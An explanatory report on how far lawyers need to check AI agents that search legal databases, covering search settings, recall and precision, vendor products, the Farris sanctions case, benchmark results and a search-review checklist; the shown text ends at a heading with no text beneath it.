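# Human review of AI agents in legal research and database searches: how much checking is enough

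## How an AI agent searches legal databases, and what there is to check

Legal research means finding the statutes, regulations and court decisions that bear on a legal question. One that a lawyer relies on for a point of law is called an authority. Lawyers have long done this research in databases, including Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, LexisNexis's Lexis and free collections such as CourtListener, which the nonprofit Free Law Project runs. Lawyers chose the search terms, read the results and searched again.

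An AI agent is an AI system that completes a task by choosing and carrying out a series of steps, such as searches, with software tools. A run is one execution of the task, from instruction to final report. Thomson Reuters launched its research agent, Deep Research, in August 2025. LexisNexis and Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, sell competing agents, and general assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can search case law through add-on connectors. Similar agents go through the documents in a lawsuit or public records about people and companies. The lawyer or official who receives the finished report has to decide how far to trust searches that she did not design.

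### How the loop works

Lawyers already search in repeated rounds when they do their own research. *Thomson Reuters Is Changing Legal Research Forever* (Dahn, 2025) describes researchers who review what they have found, change course, and use more than the search box. Westlaw's Key Numbers, for instance, sort cases by legal topic, and its citator, KeyCite, shows how later decisions and laws have treated an authority. The lawyer knows the settings of these searches because she chose them, or at least had them on her screen.

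A chatbot that answers from memory does not run a search. Its language model composes an answer from patterns learned in training. As a result, according to the survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model can fabricate citations and cannot keep up with law that changed after its training ended.

In an agent, the same kind of model operates a search tool. The model writes a request, such as search terms with a court and a date range. Ordinary software sends the request to the database and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then writes either another request or its report. Harvey's engineering post *How Agentic Search Unlocks Legal Research Intelligence* divides the cycle into planning, choosing and searching sources, reasoning about the results, a "completeness check", and answering with citations. If the check finds gaps, the agent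 searches again with refined queries. Earlier tools searched once and answered from those results.

The completeness check is the weak point because the model judges whether it has enough largely from what its own searches returned. If those searches miss a line of cases, little in the results will show the gap. Harvey reports that its early agent made only one or two searches for nearly every question, however hard, and often used only one or two sources when the question needed more. After tuning, the company says, the agent makes three to ten searches for complex questions. On Westlaw, the user has some control over when the agent stops. Thomson Reuters' *Run a Deep Research query* lists options of three, seven or ten minutes of "agent time".

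### One question, followed through

Suppose a housing adviser types this into a general assistant connected to CourtListener: can a landlord in Ohio keep the security deposit if the tenant left no forwarding address? (The question, the run and its numbers are invented. The database settings are real.)

The agent reads the question and assumes it concerns a home, though the adviser did not say so. It writes a short plan to find Ohio appeal decisions since 2010, identify the statute they apply, and look for later decisions that disagree. Its first query asks for decisions containing both "security deposit" and "forwarding address", and the database returns forty. The agent reads the first ten excerpts and opens four of the decisions, but two concern shops, so it sends a second query that excludes the word "commercial". This returns several hundred decisions, which is odd because a narrower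 search should return fewer. The agent again reads the first ten excerpts, finds two more useful cases, judges that four are enough, and writes a page and a half with four working links.

Search parameters are the settings that determine what a search can find: sources, jurisdictions, dates, document types, terms, filters, match rules and limits on results. A query is one search as sent to a database, with its terms and settings. This run had at least ten parameters.

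| Parameter | In this run | Who set it | Where the adviser could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Ohio | User | In her own question |
| Level of court | Appeal courts | Agent | In the plan, if the assistant shows one |
| Dates | 2010 onward | Agent | In the plan, if the assistant shows one |
| Terms and exclusions | Two phrases, then minus "commercial" | Agent | In the queries, if the assistant shows them |
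| Results read | First ten of each list | Agent | In a detailed log, if there is one |
| Kind of record | Court decisions, not case filings | Product default | In the database's manual |
| Search method | Keyword | Product default | In the database's manual |
| Publication status | Published decisions only | Product default | In the database's manual |
| Rule joining the terms | AND, then OR | Product default | In the database's manual |
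| Coverage | Whatever CourtListener holds | Product | On its coverage pages |

The adviser set one of the ten. The odd second result came from the rule for joining search terms. According to Free Law Project's *Advanced Search and Query Techniques*, CourtListener joins search words with AND by default, but some operators, including exclusion, can switch that default to OR. The second query accepted either phrase, whereas the first had required both, so the good cases may have ranked far below tenth place. Writing AND between the terms would have prevented this.

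A search can also miss decisions because of their publication status, and this is harder to notice. Courts mark some decisions as unpublished, which usually gives them less weight as precedent, though they can still show how judges treat a common dispute. Free Law Project's *Legal Search API*, the manual for programs that query the site, explains that a case-law search returns only published decisions unless the request asks for the others. A person searching Lexis by hand sees this choice on the screen as a filter, which ACLL's *A search tip from Lexis* points out to users. An agent can leave the default setting in place and so omit unpublished decisions without anyone having chosen to exclude them.

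Default search modes also differ between databases. CourtListener defaults to keyword search. Midpage, another case-law service, defaults to semantic search, which ranks decisions by closeness of meaning and does not require the exact words. An agent that sends the same question to both without changing the defaults runs two different kinds of search.

Nobody can change what a database covers while an agent is searching it. Free Law Project's *I can't find something when I search CourtListener. Help?* says that no system holds every legal decision, and gives the example of thousands of federal orders that LexisNexis includes among its case law and Westlaw does not. Harvey's case-law source, which draws on CourtListener, contains no unpublished opinions and may have thinner coverage of some state courts, according to Harvey's *Release Notes*. If the adviser had used Harvey and asked for unpublished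 decisions, that source would have supplied none.

### Parameters, results and conclusions

A reviewer can examine the parameters, the results or the conclusions of a run, but approving one gives little assurance about the other two. Reviewing the parameters means asking whether the search could have found the authorities that matter. Reviewing the results means checking whether the decisions it returned, including those the agent never opened, are relevant and still good law. Reviewing the conclusions means checking whether the authorities support what the report concludes from them. In the Ohio run, all four cases may be real and may support the answer, even though the search excluded every unpublished decision and everything before 2010. A chatbot that answers from memory runs no search, so a reviewer can check only its conclusions.

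Recall and precision measure how well a search did. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search found. Precision is the share of the items found that are relevant. Suppose a database holds ten decisions, five of which bear on the question. If a search returns four decisions and three are relevant, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%$$

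A reviewer can work out the precision by reading the four decisions, but not the recall, because two of the five relevant decisions are among the six that the search did not return, and she has no reason to know that they exist. A search that returned all ten would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, but would require more reading. A report that reads well and cites only relevant cases is good evidence of precision but very poor evidence of recall.

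Vendors may also report precision without recall. Harvey reports in an engineering post that its agent's precision in selecting sources rose from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9 on test questions that the company's own legal staff wrote. In the ordinary sense of precision, this means most of the sources the agent picked were right, but it doesn't show how many right sources the agent missed. Harvey says it also tracks recall, which would show this, but the post gives no number for it.

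The companies concede the point elsewhere. Harvey's *US Case Law*, a help page from June 2026, lists "find every case" research as unsupported. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product, told the technology news site VentureBeat that grabbing the wrong information, and so failing to find the right information, is "a much bigger problem than hallucinations", meaning invented content. He was talking about general chatbots that pick a poor article from a list, and Westlaw competes with them. His ranking still seems right for readers of any search report, because they can catch an invented case in seconds by following its link but have no link that would reveal a missing one.

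### What the products show before, during and after a run

The user can change the search parameters most easily before a run. LexisNexis's assistant, Lexis+ with Protégé, presents a plan before executing it, and the user can correct the jurisdiction or add and remove data sources, according to *LexisNexis Unveils Legal Intelligence Engine, Rebuilding Protégé Around Dynamic Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a report by the legal technology blog LawSites on a company briefing. The same release lets the system check and redo its work, so the approved plan does not determine every later query.

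Harvey is less clear than its marketing suggests about whether users must approve an agent's plan. Harvey's *Long Horizon Agents*, a help page for a feature in early access, says in answer to a question about trust that users approve the plan before work starts. But according to the instructions higher up the same page, the agent proceeds on its own unless the user asks to see the plan. On Westlaw, the user picks the agent time, writes the question and selects a jurisdiction, and the instructions list no step between "Send" and the run.

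While an agent is running, these companies mostly just let the user watch. Thomson Reuters shows research steps and status as the agent works, and Dahn told VentureBeat that people can view the process but the agent executes all of it. LexisNexis describes a display of the data in use at each step. Harvey's agent also pauses to ask the user when something is ambiguous, though the user can skip the question and leave the choice to the software. Harvey tells users they can close the program during a run, which leaves nobody watching, and come back when the work is done.

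After a run, the user gets the report, its citations and some account of how the agent produced it. According to Thomson Reuters' *What is Deep Research?*, this account includes a research log of the questions explored, the sources consulted and the conclusions reached. On that description, the log is closer to a narrative than to a system log, which would record each query as the database received it. Vendors also sell tools for checking the finished report. LexisNexis's Shepard's Verify checks whether a citation is real and still good law, as Dickason (2026) explains in *From Chat to Work*. Because it checks the authorities in the document, it cannot fix a badly designed search. Thomson Reuters says its Deep Research Verify also helps identify relevant authority missing from the original report.

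General assistants with a connector leave more of the settings to the model. *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (O'Diah, 2026) describes ready-made tools for search and citation checking, plus two generic tools that let the model find the available filters and set them itself. When O'Diah wrote, in May 2026, Free Law Project was still building its citator, so the connector could confirm that a case existed but had no dedicated tool for checking whether it was still good law. With Thomson Reuters' connector, Claude hands the question to the company's own agent, which designs the searches. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal MCP connector* gives a limit of three US jurisdictions.

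LexisNexis's *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI* (Dickason, 2026) warns that, in such arrangements, a general model may mix its own citations with material from the database, leading the reader to think the whole answer rests on the database. It also warns that the same question may produce different answers at different times. It gives no figures for how often either happened in the company's tests, and LexisNexis sells an alternative to these arrangements. Reviewers can still act on the first warning by checking which citations came from the search.

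None of these companies tells lawyers to rely on the output unchecked. LexisNexis's general counsel, Alexandra Smyth, told LawSites that a user can set the system to work on a brief but must review the result, because "you're still responsible for what you file". Thomson Reuters is blunter, although its help page *Use Deep Research* promises "comprehensive, accurate answers you can trust" near the top. Further down, the company warns that Deep Research can occasionally produce inaccuracies, and that nobody should rely on its summary and list of authorities to advise a client, to write a brief or motion, or for any other purpose without further research.

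## What goes wrong when nobody reviews the search

If a lawyer relies on an agent's report without checking it, some errors will probably be discovered anyway, for instance when an opponent looks up an invented case. But a poorly designed search mostly produces omissions, which are much harder to count and may never be discovered.

### Errors that show and errors that do not

A reader can find some errors by comparing the report with the sources it cites. These visible errors include invented cases and false quotations, though false quotations take longer to find. An error is invisible when every citation checks out but something is missing. The most serious example is a controlling authority, meaning one the court must follow, that no query retrieved.

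| Error | What exposes it | Do the report's own links help? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Looking up the citation | Yes |
| False quotation | Searching the text of the cited decision | Yes |
| Misstated holding (what the court decided) | Reading the cited decision | Yes, for a reader who knows some law |
| Reasoning that rests on an overruled case | Running every case in the reasoning through a citator | Sometimes |
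| Controlling case never retrieved | A new search with other settings, or a person who knows the field | No |

The same applies outside case law. A report on a company can describe ten lawsuits correctly and miss an eleventh filed under the company's former name.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Lexis+ AI, an earlier LexisNexis assistant. Asked about abortion law, the assistant answered with the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The answer linked to a different decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey* and was still good law. A reader who followed the link would have found a real case that supported the answer, and would have needed to know about *Dobbs* to see the mistake.

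### A sanctions case: United States v. Farris

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, gives a detailed account of visible errors that nobody caught before filing. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug-trafficking case. The trial judge found that he had played a leadership role, which raised his offence level under the federal Sentencing Guidelines by two, and Farris appealed the increase. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload the trial court documents to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI platform, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe spent six hours adding to the draft and filed it. He repeated the process for the reply brief.

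The judges grew suspicious when they saw the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that do not appear in the sources cited for them. All three sources are real: the official commentary to the Guidelines and two of the court's earlier decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. The judges looked for the quoted words elsewhere and found nothing similar, so a mix-up of citations was unlikely.

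The main brief also misdescribed both decisions. It said the court had reversed a role increase in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. The court set aside an increase in *Anthony*, but on a narrow point about how to count under the guideline, which had no bearing on Farris. The brief quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone, but that defendant had conceded that he did.

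Howe admitted he had not adequately checked the draft and told the court he had no disciplinary record in forty years of practice. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, referred the matter to its chief judge for possible discipline and sent the opinion to the Kentucky bar. It also ordered a new lawyer and new briefs. Howe had filed the main brief on 21 October 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572*, so Farris lost more than five months before his appeal started again.

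The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe. It had dealt with similar errors weeks earlier in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes briefs in that case with invented quotations and real cases that did not address the point at issue.

The judges asked Howe for a copy of each authority he had cited, from Westlaw or LexisNexis. That request is a good test for false quotations and misstated holdings, but it cannot reveal a better authority that the brief left out. The opinion does not discuss omissions, and the judges left the merits of the appeal for later. The opinion also does not say whether CoCounsel searched for authorities or drafted mainly from the uploaded documents. *Farris* is therefore strong evidence that a lawyer can work on an AI draft for hours without checking it, but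 it does not show how often searches miss relevant authorities.

### Why counts of court cases say little about omissions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions that involve AI-invented material. Willison (2025) found 116 cases on it in May 2025. By the end of May 2026 there were 1,522. The legal software vendor Vaquill (2026) reports 2,184 as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. Hicks (2026) gives a consistent figure of "more than 2,000" in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

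The total keeps growing, but the pace may have slowed. Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the worldwide number of cases with AI-generated errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. More people may be looking up their citations, or the tools may be inventing fewer of them, but a reviewer couldn't tell from either explanation whether searches now miss less.

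This is because Charlotin, with a few exceptions, lists a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He labels the errors as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* reports an analysis of 3,609 documented errors by the company LawDistrict. LawDistrict classed 53% as fabricated citations, 26% as misrepresented cases and 20% as false quotations, so almost none could have been classed as omissions.

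To reach such a list, an error has to get into a court filing, somebody has to notice it, and the judge has to connect it with AI and write about it. An invented case clears these hurdles easily, because a failed look-up is close to proof. An omission can fall at any of them:

- A client who drops a good claim because of incomplete research never files anything.
- If the opponent cites the missing case, the court applies it and the other side loses, which is an ordinary event in litigation. Lawyers overlooked cases long before AI, so the judge has little reason to ask about software.
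- If neither side finds the missing case, and the judge doesn't either, nobody knows that there was an error.

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) summarises *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, in which the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi in October 2026. A law clerk had used generative AI on a temporary order, which cited a nonexistent appeal decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. The appeal judges also wrote that the lower court, or its AI agent, "ignored and manipulated governing law". The invented material had already given them reason to suspect AI. An order with the same legal fault but real citations might have led to an ordinary reversal, with no mention of AI.

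The people on these lists also differ from the users of commercial research agents. LawDistrict found that 60% of the US cases involved people who represented themselves, and these people often have access only to a general chatbot. The lists also differ in what they count as a case. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a British count that reached 100 by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

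Better tools could make omissions harder to discover. If an agent cites only real cases and quotes them correctly, its report lacks the clues that led the judges in *Farris* to look more closely.

### How one wrong setting carries through a run

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that twenty decisions matter to the Ohio question from the previous section. Two of that run's settings, 2010 onward and published decisions only, exclude eight of them. The ranking places eight of the remaining twelve high enough for the agent to read, and the agent uses four of those.

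$$\text{recall} = \frac{12}{20} \times \frac{8}{12} \times \frac{4}{8} = \frac{4}{20} = 20\%$$

The first fraction would have capped recall at 60% even if the agent had read every result and used every relevant decision among them. Reading more can raise the second and third fractions, but raising the first requires changing the settings or working around them.

The wrong setting also affects the agent's later judgments, because each step takes its material from the one before:

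1. The agent picks the terms for its next query from the decisions it has just read. If the excluded decisions use other words, it has no prompt to try those words.
2. The four recent decisions agree, so at the completeness check the agent concludes that the law is settled.
3. A citation check confirms that the four decisions exist and are still good law. They do and they are.
4. The report describes what "Ohio courts" hold. If it drops the words "published, since 2010", the reader loses the last sign that anything was out of range.

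Even if the search is flawed, every later step can be correct given what the search returned, so a reviewer who repeats only the later steps, even carefully, will tend to agree with the agent.

An agent can sometimes recover from a date limit that excludes a leading case. Courts cite older decisions, so an agent that reads a 2015 case may find a citation to the leading case from 1995 and fetch it. A wrong jurisdiction is harder to recover from. Ohio decisions mostly cite other Ohio decisions, so an agent that searched Ohio by mistake will mostly find more Ohio cases.

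In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) measured how bad retrieval affects a simpler system that searches once and then answers. They wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and matched each to the passage that answers it, among 4,876 passages from a judges' handbook. Then they combined three retrieval models, which choose the passages, with two language models, which write the answers.

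Replacing OpenAI's retrieval model with the best one raised the share of correct answers from 76.5% to 94%, while the choice of language model changed it by only 1.6 points. Butler and Butler call an answer a "retrieval error" when the retrieved passages support it but it is wrong because the search missed the right passage. This is an invisible error in the sense used here, because comparing the answer with its sources would not reveal the mistake.

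The results call for caution, partly because Isaacus, the company that published the test, also makes the retrieval model that won. The questions deliberately share few words with the passages, which puts weak retrieval models at a greater disadvantage, and a system that searches once can't correct itself as an agent might. The paper also claims that poor retrieval causes most hallucinations, but its own figures make this less convincing. The Google and OpenAI retrieval models found the right passage about equally often (53% and 52%), yet 13% of the answers based on Google's contained unsupported material, against 8.5% for OpenAI's. The narrower finding, that a language model can't make up for a passage it never receives, is better supported.

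### From counting false statements to counting missing ones

Early tests of legal AI mostly checked for false statements. Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested two Thomson Reuters products, one LexisNexis product and the general model GPT-4 on 202 questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The three legal products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers correct and properly supported.

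Those products were chat assistants that predate today's agents, so the percentages are out of date, but the scoring rule is still instructive. Magesh and colleagues coded an answer as correct if it was true and relevant, even if it did not fully address the question. An answer could therefore pass if it stated the general rule but left out the exception that decided the case.

In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, took the opposite approach and failed any answer that lacked a required element. Fifteen practising US attorneys, with an average of fifteen years' experience, wrote and reviewed 413 research questions. Each question took about four hours of attorney time and came with a model answer, a list of sources and an average of 9.4 criteria that the attorneys considered individually necessary and together sufficient for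 a correct answer.

The agents had five tools, which let them search the web, search case law on CourtListener, read web pages, find passages in documents they had already fetched, and submit an answer. Each run could last up to three hours, though 95% finished within about 50 minutes. Drozdov and colleagues used what they call all-pass grading, which counts an answer as fully correct only if it meets every criterion and every web address it cites is valid. They also reported partial credit, with each criterion worth one to three points depending on its importance.

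The table covers six of the thirteen models tested and gives the share of questions each got fully right without any tools.

| Model | Fully correct | Weighted partial credit | Fully correct, no tools | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% | 28.7 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% | 66.8 | $7.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% | 52.1 | $2.46 |
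| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% | 21.5 | $0.79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% | 112.3 | $1.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% | 94.4 | $1.90 |

The best model earned 85.4% of the credit but was fully correct on only 42.9% of the questions. Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. If an answer has nine criteria and an independent 85.4% chance of meeting each, it will meet all nine only about 24% of the time:

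$$0.854^9 \approx 0.24$$

Claude Opus 4.8 did better than that, which suggests that its misses are concentrated in the harder questions. Searching clearly helped, but even without tools the model earned 63% of the weighted credit. Answers from memory can therefore contain much correct law yet almost never be complete.

All-pass grading may be too harsh on an answer that lacks only a detail, since a lawyer can easily add it if she knows it is missing. Models were fully correct on 41.8% of questions with six criteria or fewer and on 15.2% of those with thirteen or more, so the score depends partly on how finely the attorneys divided the answer. Still, about 41% of the failures missed at least one criterion of the highest weight, which the attorneys used for the central legal conclusion. Many of the others lacked a specific statute, rule or controlling authority.

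The source check best indicates how much a reviewer would catch by following links. Across the thirteen models, 72.8% of runs failed. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every criterion and failed only because a cited address was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed. Bad links alone account for about 6% of the failures. In the rest, the answer itself was incomplete or wrong.

The benchmark doesn't show how many of those failures began in the search. Drozdov and colleagues graded final answers, so a model that never found a controlling case and a model that found it and misread it could lose the same points. Their published sample question asks whether a Virginia haulage company can stop paying the lease on two faulty refrigerated trailers after the manufacturer goes bankrupt. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all valid, and failed because it missed one criterion. Grok 4.3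 never searched CourtListener and earned 76% of the credit. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion after 174 tool calls but failed because it cited nothing, and its answer was the only one of the three with a fault that was obvious from reading it.

Every model did worse on questions that required it to combine several authorities or resolve a conflict between them. The models got 20.4% of these questions fully right, against 29.9% of the others. The gap shrank but persisted when Drozdov and colleagues adjusted for the number of criteria and sources. Agents that stop once they find a consistent line of cases would produce roughly this pattern, though the scores don't prove that this is the cause. Averages also varied by field of law, from 44.2% for health law to 14.9% for family law.

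Models that took more turns were not necessarily more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 took 11.7 turns per question, the fewest of any model, while Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 and was fully correct on only 15.5% of questions. Reviewers therefore can't assume that a long search log means a thorough search. However, this finding compares different models, so it doesn't show whether a Westlaw user would get a better report by giving the same agent ten minutes instead of three.

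Drozdov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for the grading and compared its marks with those of three attorneys on 341 criteria. It agreed with the attorneys' majority view 87.4% of the time, while the attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time. GPT-5.4 erred slightly towards strictness, so the true scores may be a little higher.

Other limits bear more directly on legal practice. The agents searched the open web and CourtListener, without Westlaw, Lexis or a citator, so the scores do not apply to the commercial research agents. The lack of a citator may matter less than expected, since models scored about average on questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law. Each model answered each question only once, so it is unclear how much its answers vary between runs. All the questions concern US law and have an objective answer, which much legal work lacks. The paper gives no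 score for lawyers on the same questions. An earlier Vals AI study with different questions found that AI tools equalled or beat lawyers on accuracy, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

All thirteen models came out between February and June 2026, and newer ones do better. The live leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), listed 91 models on 5 November. It uses only the 208 questions that Vals AI keeps private, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the paper's, though Claude Opus 4.8 scored a similar 43.75% there. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, one question ahead of Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which tied at 55.29%. Muse Spark took about five minutes and cost $0.59 per question, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 57 minutes and cost $23.06. Questions with conflicting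 authorities remain the hardest type. Gemini 4 Carbon got 116 of the 208 questions fully right, and its other 92 answers lacked a required element, contained an error or cited a bad source.

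## Setting and approving the search before it runs

A wrong setting is easiest to correct before the search runs. Afterwards, the reviewer has to notice that something is missing, work out which setting excluded it, and search again. An approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person approves the next step, is most useful between the agent's plan and its first query.

Westlaw's instructions don't mention a step for approving the search before it runs, but users can still write the important settings into the question. If a product shows a search plan, the reviewer should ask to see the actual query and its filters, because a line such as "search Pennsylvania employment cases" could describe a thorough search or a useless one.

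### Ten settings to check

The nearest tested practice comes from medicine. A systematic review gathers all the research on a clinical question, usually with a Boolean query, which joins search terms with AND, OR and NOT. Since 2008, librarians who write these queries have had a checklist called PRESS for reviewing one another's work. *PRESS Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies* (McGowan, Sampson and colleagues, 2016) updated the checklist and collected the research behind it. The searcher submits the research question, the name of the database and the query "exactly as run", with the number of results for each line. The reviewer then checks six things: whether the query matches the question, the Boolean operators, subject headings, free-text terms, spelling and syntax, and limits and filters.

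The table below adapts that checklist to law and adds settings that matter for agents, such as the stopping rule.

| Setting | What a wrong one looks like | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Legal question, as the agent restated it | "Can she be evicted?" has become "Can she be evicted for unpaid rent?" | Every other ground for eviction |
| Jurisdictions and court levels | State courts only, on a point that federal law also governs | Federal law that overrides the state's |
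| "As of" date | "Current law", for events in 2021 | The version of the statute in force in 2021 |
| Sources and their gaps | One case-law database, with no note of what it lacks | Regulations, and courts the database covers thinly |
| Unpublished and administrative decisions | The default, published court decisions only | How judges and agencies treat routine disputes |
| Terms and synonyms | The client's own word, "fired" | Decisions that say "discharged" or "terminated" |
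| Boolean logic and fields | AND between two synonyms, or a search of titles only | Decisions that use one synonym, or discuss the point only in the text |
| Exclusions | NOT "criminal" | Civil decisions that mention a criminal case once |
| Cap on results read | The first ten, however long the list | Relevant decisions ranked eleventh or lower |
| Stopping rule | Stop when several cases agree | The line of cases that disagrees |

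The reviewer should check the question first, because an agent that has misread it can search competently for the wrong thing. She can compare the agent's version with the client's and look for facts that the agent added or dropped. McGowan and colleagues surveyed 117 people, mostly librarians, who search for systematic reviews and similar reports. In the survey, 81% gave the checklist item about the question the top rating for importance, a higher share than for any other item.

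*Legal Research*, a guide from the Vanderbilt AI Law Lab, warns that models may mix up the standards of different jurisdictions or apply federal law where state law governs. Court level needs a separate check because a state may send different kinds of appeal to different courts. Trial-court decisions usually bind no other court, but they may be the only decisions available on a new statute.

The "as of" date covers both the date whose law governs the client's facts and the date up to which the search is current. *PRISMA-S*, a standard for reporting the searches in systematic reviews, calls for the search date beside each complete query, and a lawyer could record it the same way in the file. Neither date is a reason to leave out older decisions, because courts go on applying a decision until a higher court or a legislature displaces it.

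Limits of this kind can exclude many relevant studies. McGowan and colleagues describe an experiment by Karimi and colleagues, who tried to repeat the published searches of 15 systematic reviews on drug topics and found only 27% of the relevant studies on average. Karimi and colleagues then removed limits such as dates and publication types, and broadened some of the terms. Recall rose to 79% without a large drop in precision, because the longer lists also contained more relevant studies. The experiment changed limits and terms together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

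The reviewer needs to know what each database lacks for the courts and years in question. A firm's own document bank is also a source, and Walker points out in *Governing agentic AI in legal practice* that an agent relying on one superseded clause in such a bank can spread the error across dozens of matters. The reviewer should see the query for each database the agent will search. PRESS once had a seventh item on adapting the search to other databases, but McGowan and colleagues dropped it because a reviewer who sees only one query can't judge the others.

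Administrative decisions matter most in fields such as tax, immigration and benefits, where agencies decide most disputes and courts hear only some of the appeals. A search of court decisions alone will find little about how a typical case ends.

Language models can help choose search terms, and the Vanderbilt guide recommends them for this. The reviewer can ask for a list of synonyms before the agent writes any query, then add the words that the statute and the courts use. Even good terms work better for some questions than for others. Waffenschmidt and colleagues, whose study McGowan and colleagues also report, tested simple searches on 25 drug reviews, using the two most characteristic concepts of each review's question. Recall averaged 90% but ranged from 41% to 100% across individual reviews. Adding PubMed's "related articles" search raised recall to 98% or more. Lawyers can similarly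 supplement a search by following the citations in decisions they have read and those a citator lists.

Subject headings are not fully dependable because people and software both make mistakes in assigning them. Tai and colleagues found that 21 of 501 articles on topics relevant to breast cancer patients lacked the heading for breast cancer. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* reports that 9.6% of the records it identified had a broader heading although a more precise one existed. Relying on Westlaw's Key Numbers alone carries the same kind of risk.

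Exclusions in a query warrant suspicion, but they don't need to be banned. Wilczynski and colleagues found a fairly safe way to use NOT, which was to exclude only words that occurred in irrelevant results and in none of the relevant ones. For one set of search terms, this raised precision from 10% to 15.2% with no loss of recall. A legal reviewer rarely has a full list of relevant decisions to test against, but she can have the agent run the query with and without the exclusion and then read a few of the decisions it removed.

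The last two settings determine when the agent stops reading a list of results and when it stops searching. A fixed cap on reading is the same for a list of 12 results as for one of 1,200, so it makes more sense to have the agent read until it finds, say, 20 irrelevant results in a row. The rule for ending the search could follow *ScholarQuest* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search for academic papers. *ScholarQuest* built its answer lists in rounds, each combining a check of the papers already found with a separate search for omissions. A legal agent could likewise keep searching until a differently worded query finds nothing new, though this works only if the filters are right.

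### A plan with four faults

Suppose a legal aid lawyer in Pennsylvania asks an agent about a client who resigned after her employer cut her hours. The agent proposes the plan below. (The client, the plan and its faults are invented. The courts and the wording of the statute are real.)

1. Question: is a worker who resigned in March 2024, after her employer cut her week from 40 hours to 22, eligible for unemployment benefits in Pennsylvania?
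2. Courts: Pennsylvania Supreme Court and Superior Court.
3. Dates: law in force in March 2024, decisions from 2019 to today.
4. Sources: the statute, the agency's regulations and a commercial case-law database.
5. Status: published and unpublished decisions.
6. Terms: (quit OR resign! OR "voluntarily leaving") AND "good cause" AND (hours OR schedule). The exclamation mark stands for any ending.
7. Fields: full text.
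8. Exclusions: NOT misconduct.
9. Results read: the first 50, then onward until 20 in a row are irrelevant.
10. Stop: when a new query in different words and the citations in the cases already read both produce nothing new.

The plan looks careful, and six of its lines need no change. The lawyer corrects the other four.

| Line | Correction | What comes into reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Add the Commonwealth Court | Most appeal decisions on unemployment benefits |
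| 3 | Remove the 2019 start date | Older Supreme Court decisions that set the test still in use |
| 6 | Add "necessitous and compelling" as an alternative to "good cause" | Decisions that apply the statute's own test |
| 8 | Delete the exclusion | Decisions that mention misconduct without turning on it |

The worst of the four faults is that the plan leaves out the Commonwealth Court. Pennsylvania has two intermediate appeal courts, and this is the one that hears appeals from the unemployment agency. The Superior Court is a natural guess because it handles most other appeals. It also heard unemployment appeals before the Commonwealth Court opened in 1970, so a lawyer who removes the plan's start date has a reason to keep the Superior Court in it.

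The error in the terms is easy to make because the test in many states is whether a worker had "good cause" to leave, while Pennsylvania's statute requires a "necessitous and compelling" reason. The agent's search would still return results, since "good cause" appears in many Pennsylvania employment decisions. Counting the results for each part of the query, as PRESS requires, would show a sharp drop where "good cause" is added.

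The exclusion was meant to remove cases about workers dismissed for misconduct. But the statute covers misconduct and resignation in the same section, so the agent would also miss any decision that quotes the section in full, and the disputes in which the employer says it dismissed the worker and she says she resigned.

One fault can also hide the benefit of fixing another. If the lawyer corrected only the terms, the agent would search for the right words in decisions from a court that no longer hears these appeals. It would find little, and she would think the new terms hadn't helped. She should therefore check all ten lines before using a trial query to judge the plan.

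### How often searches go wrong, and what review changes

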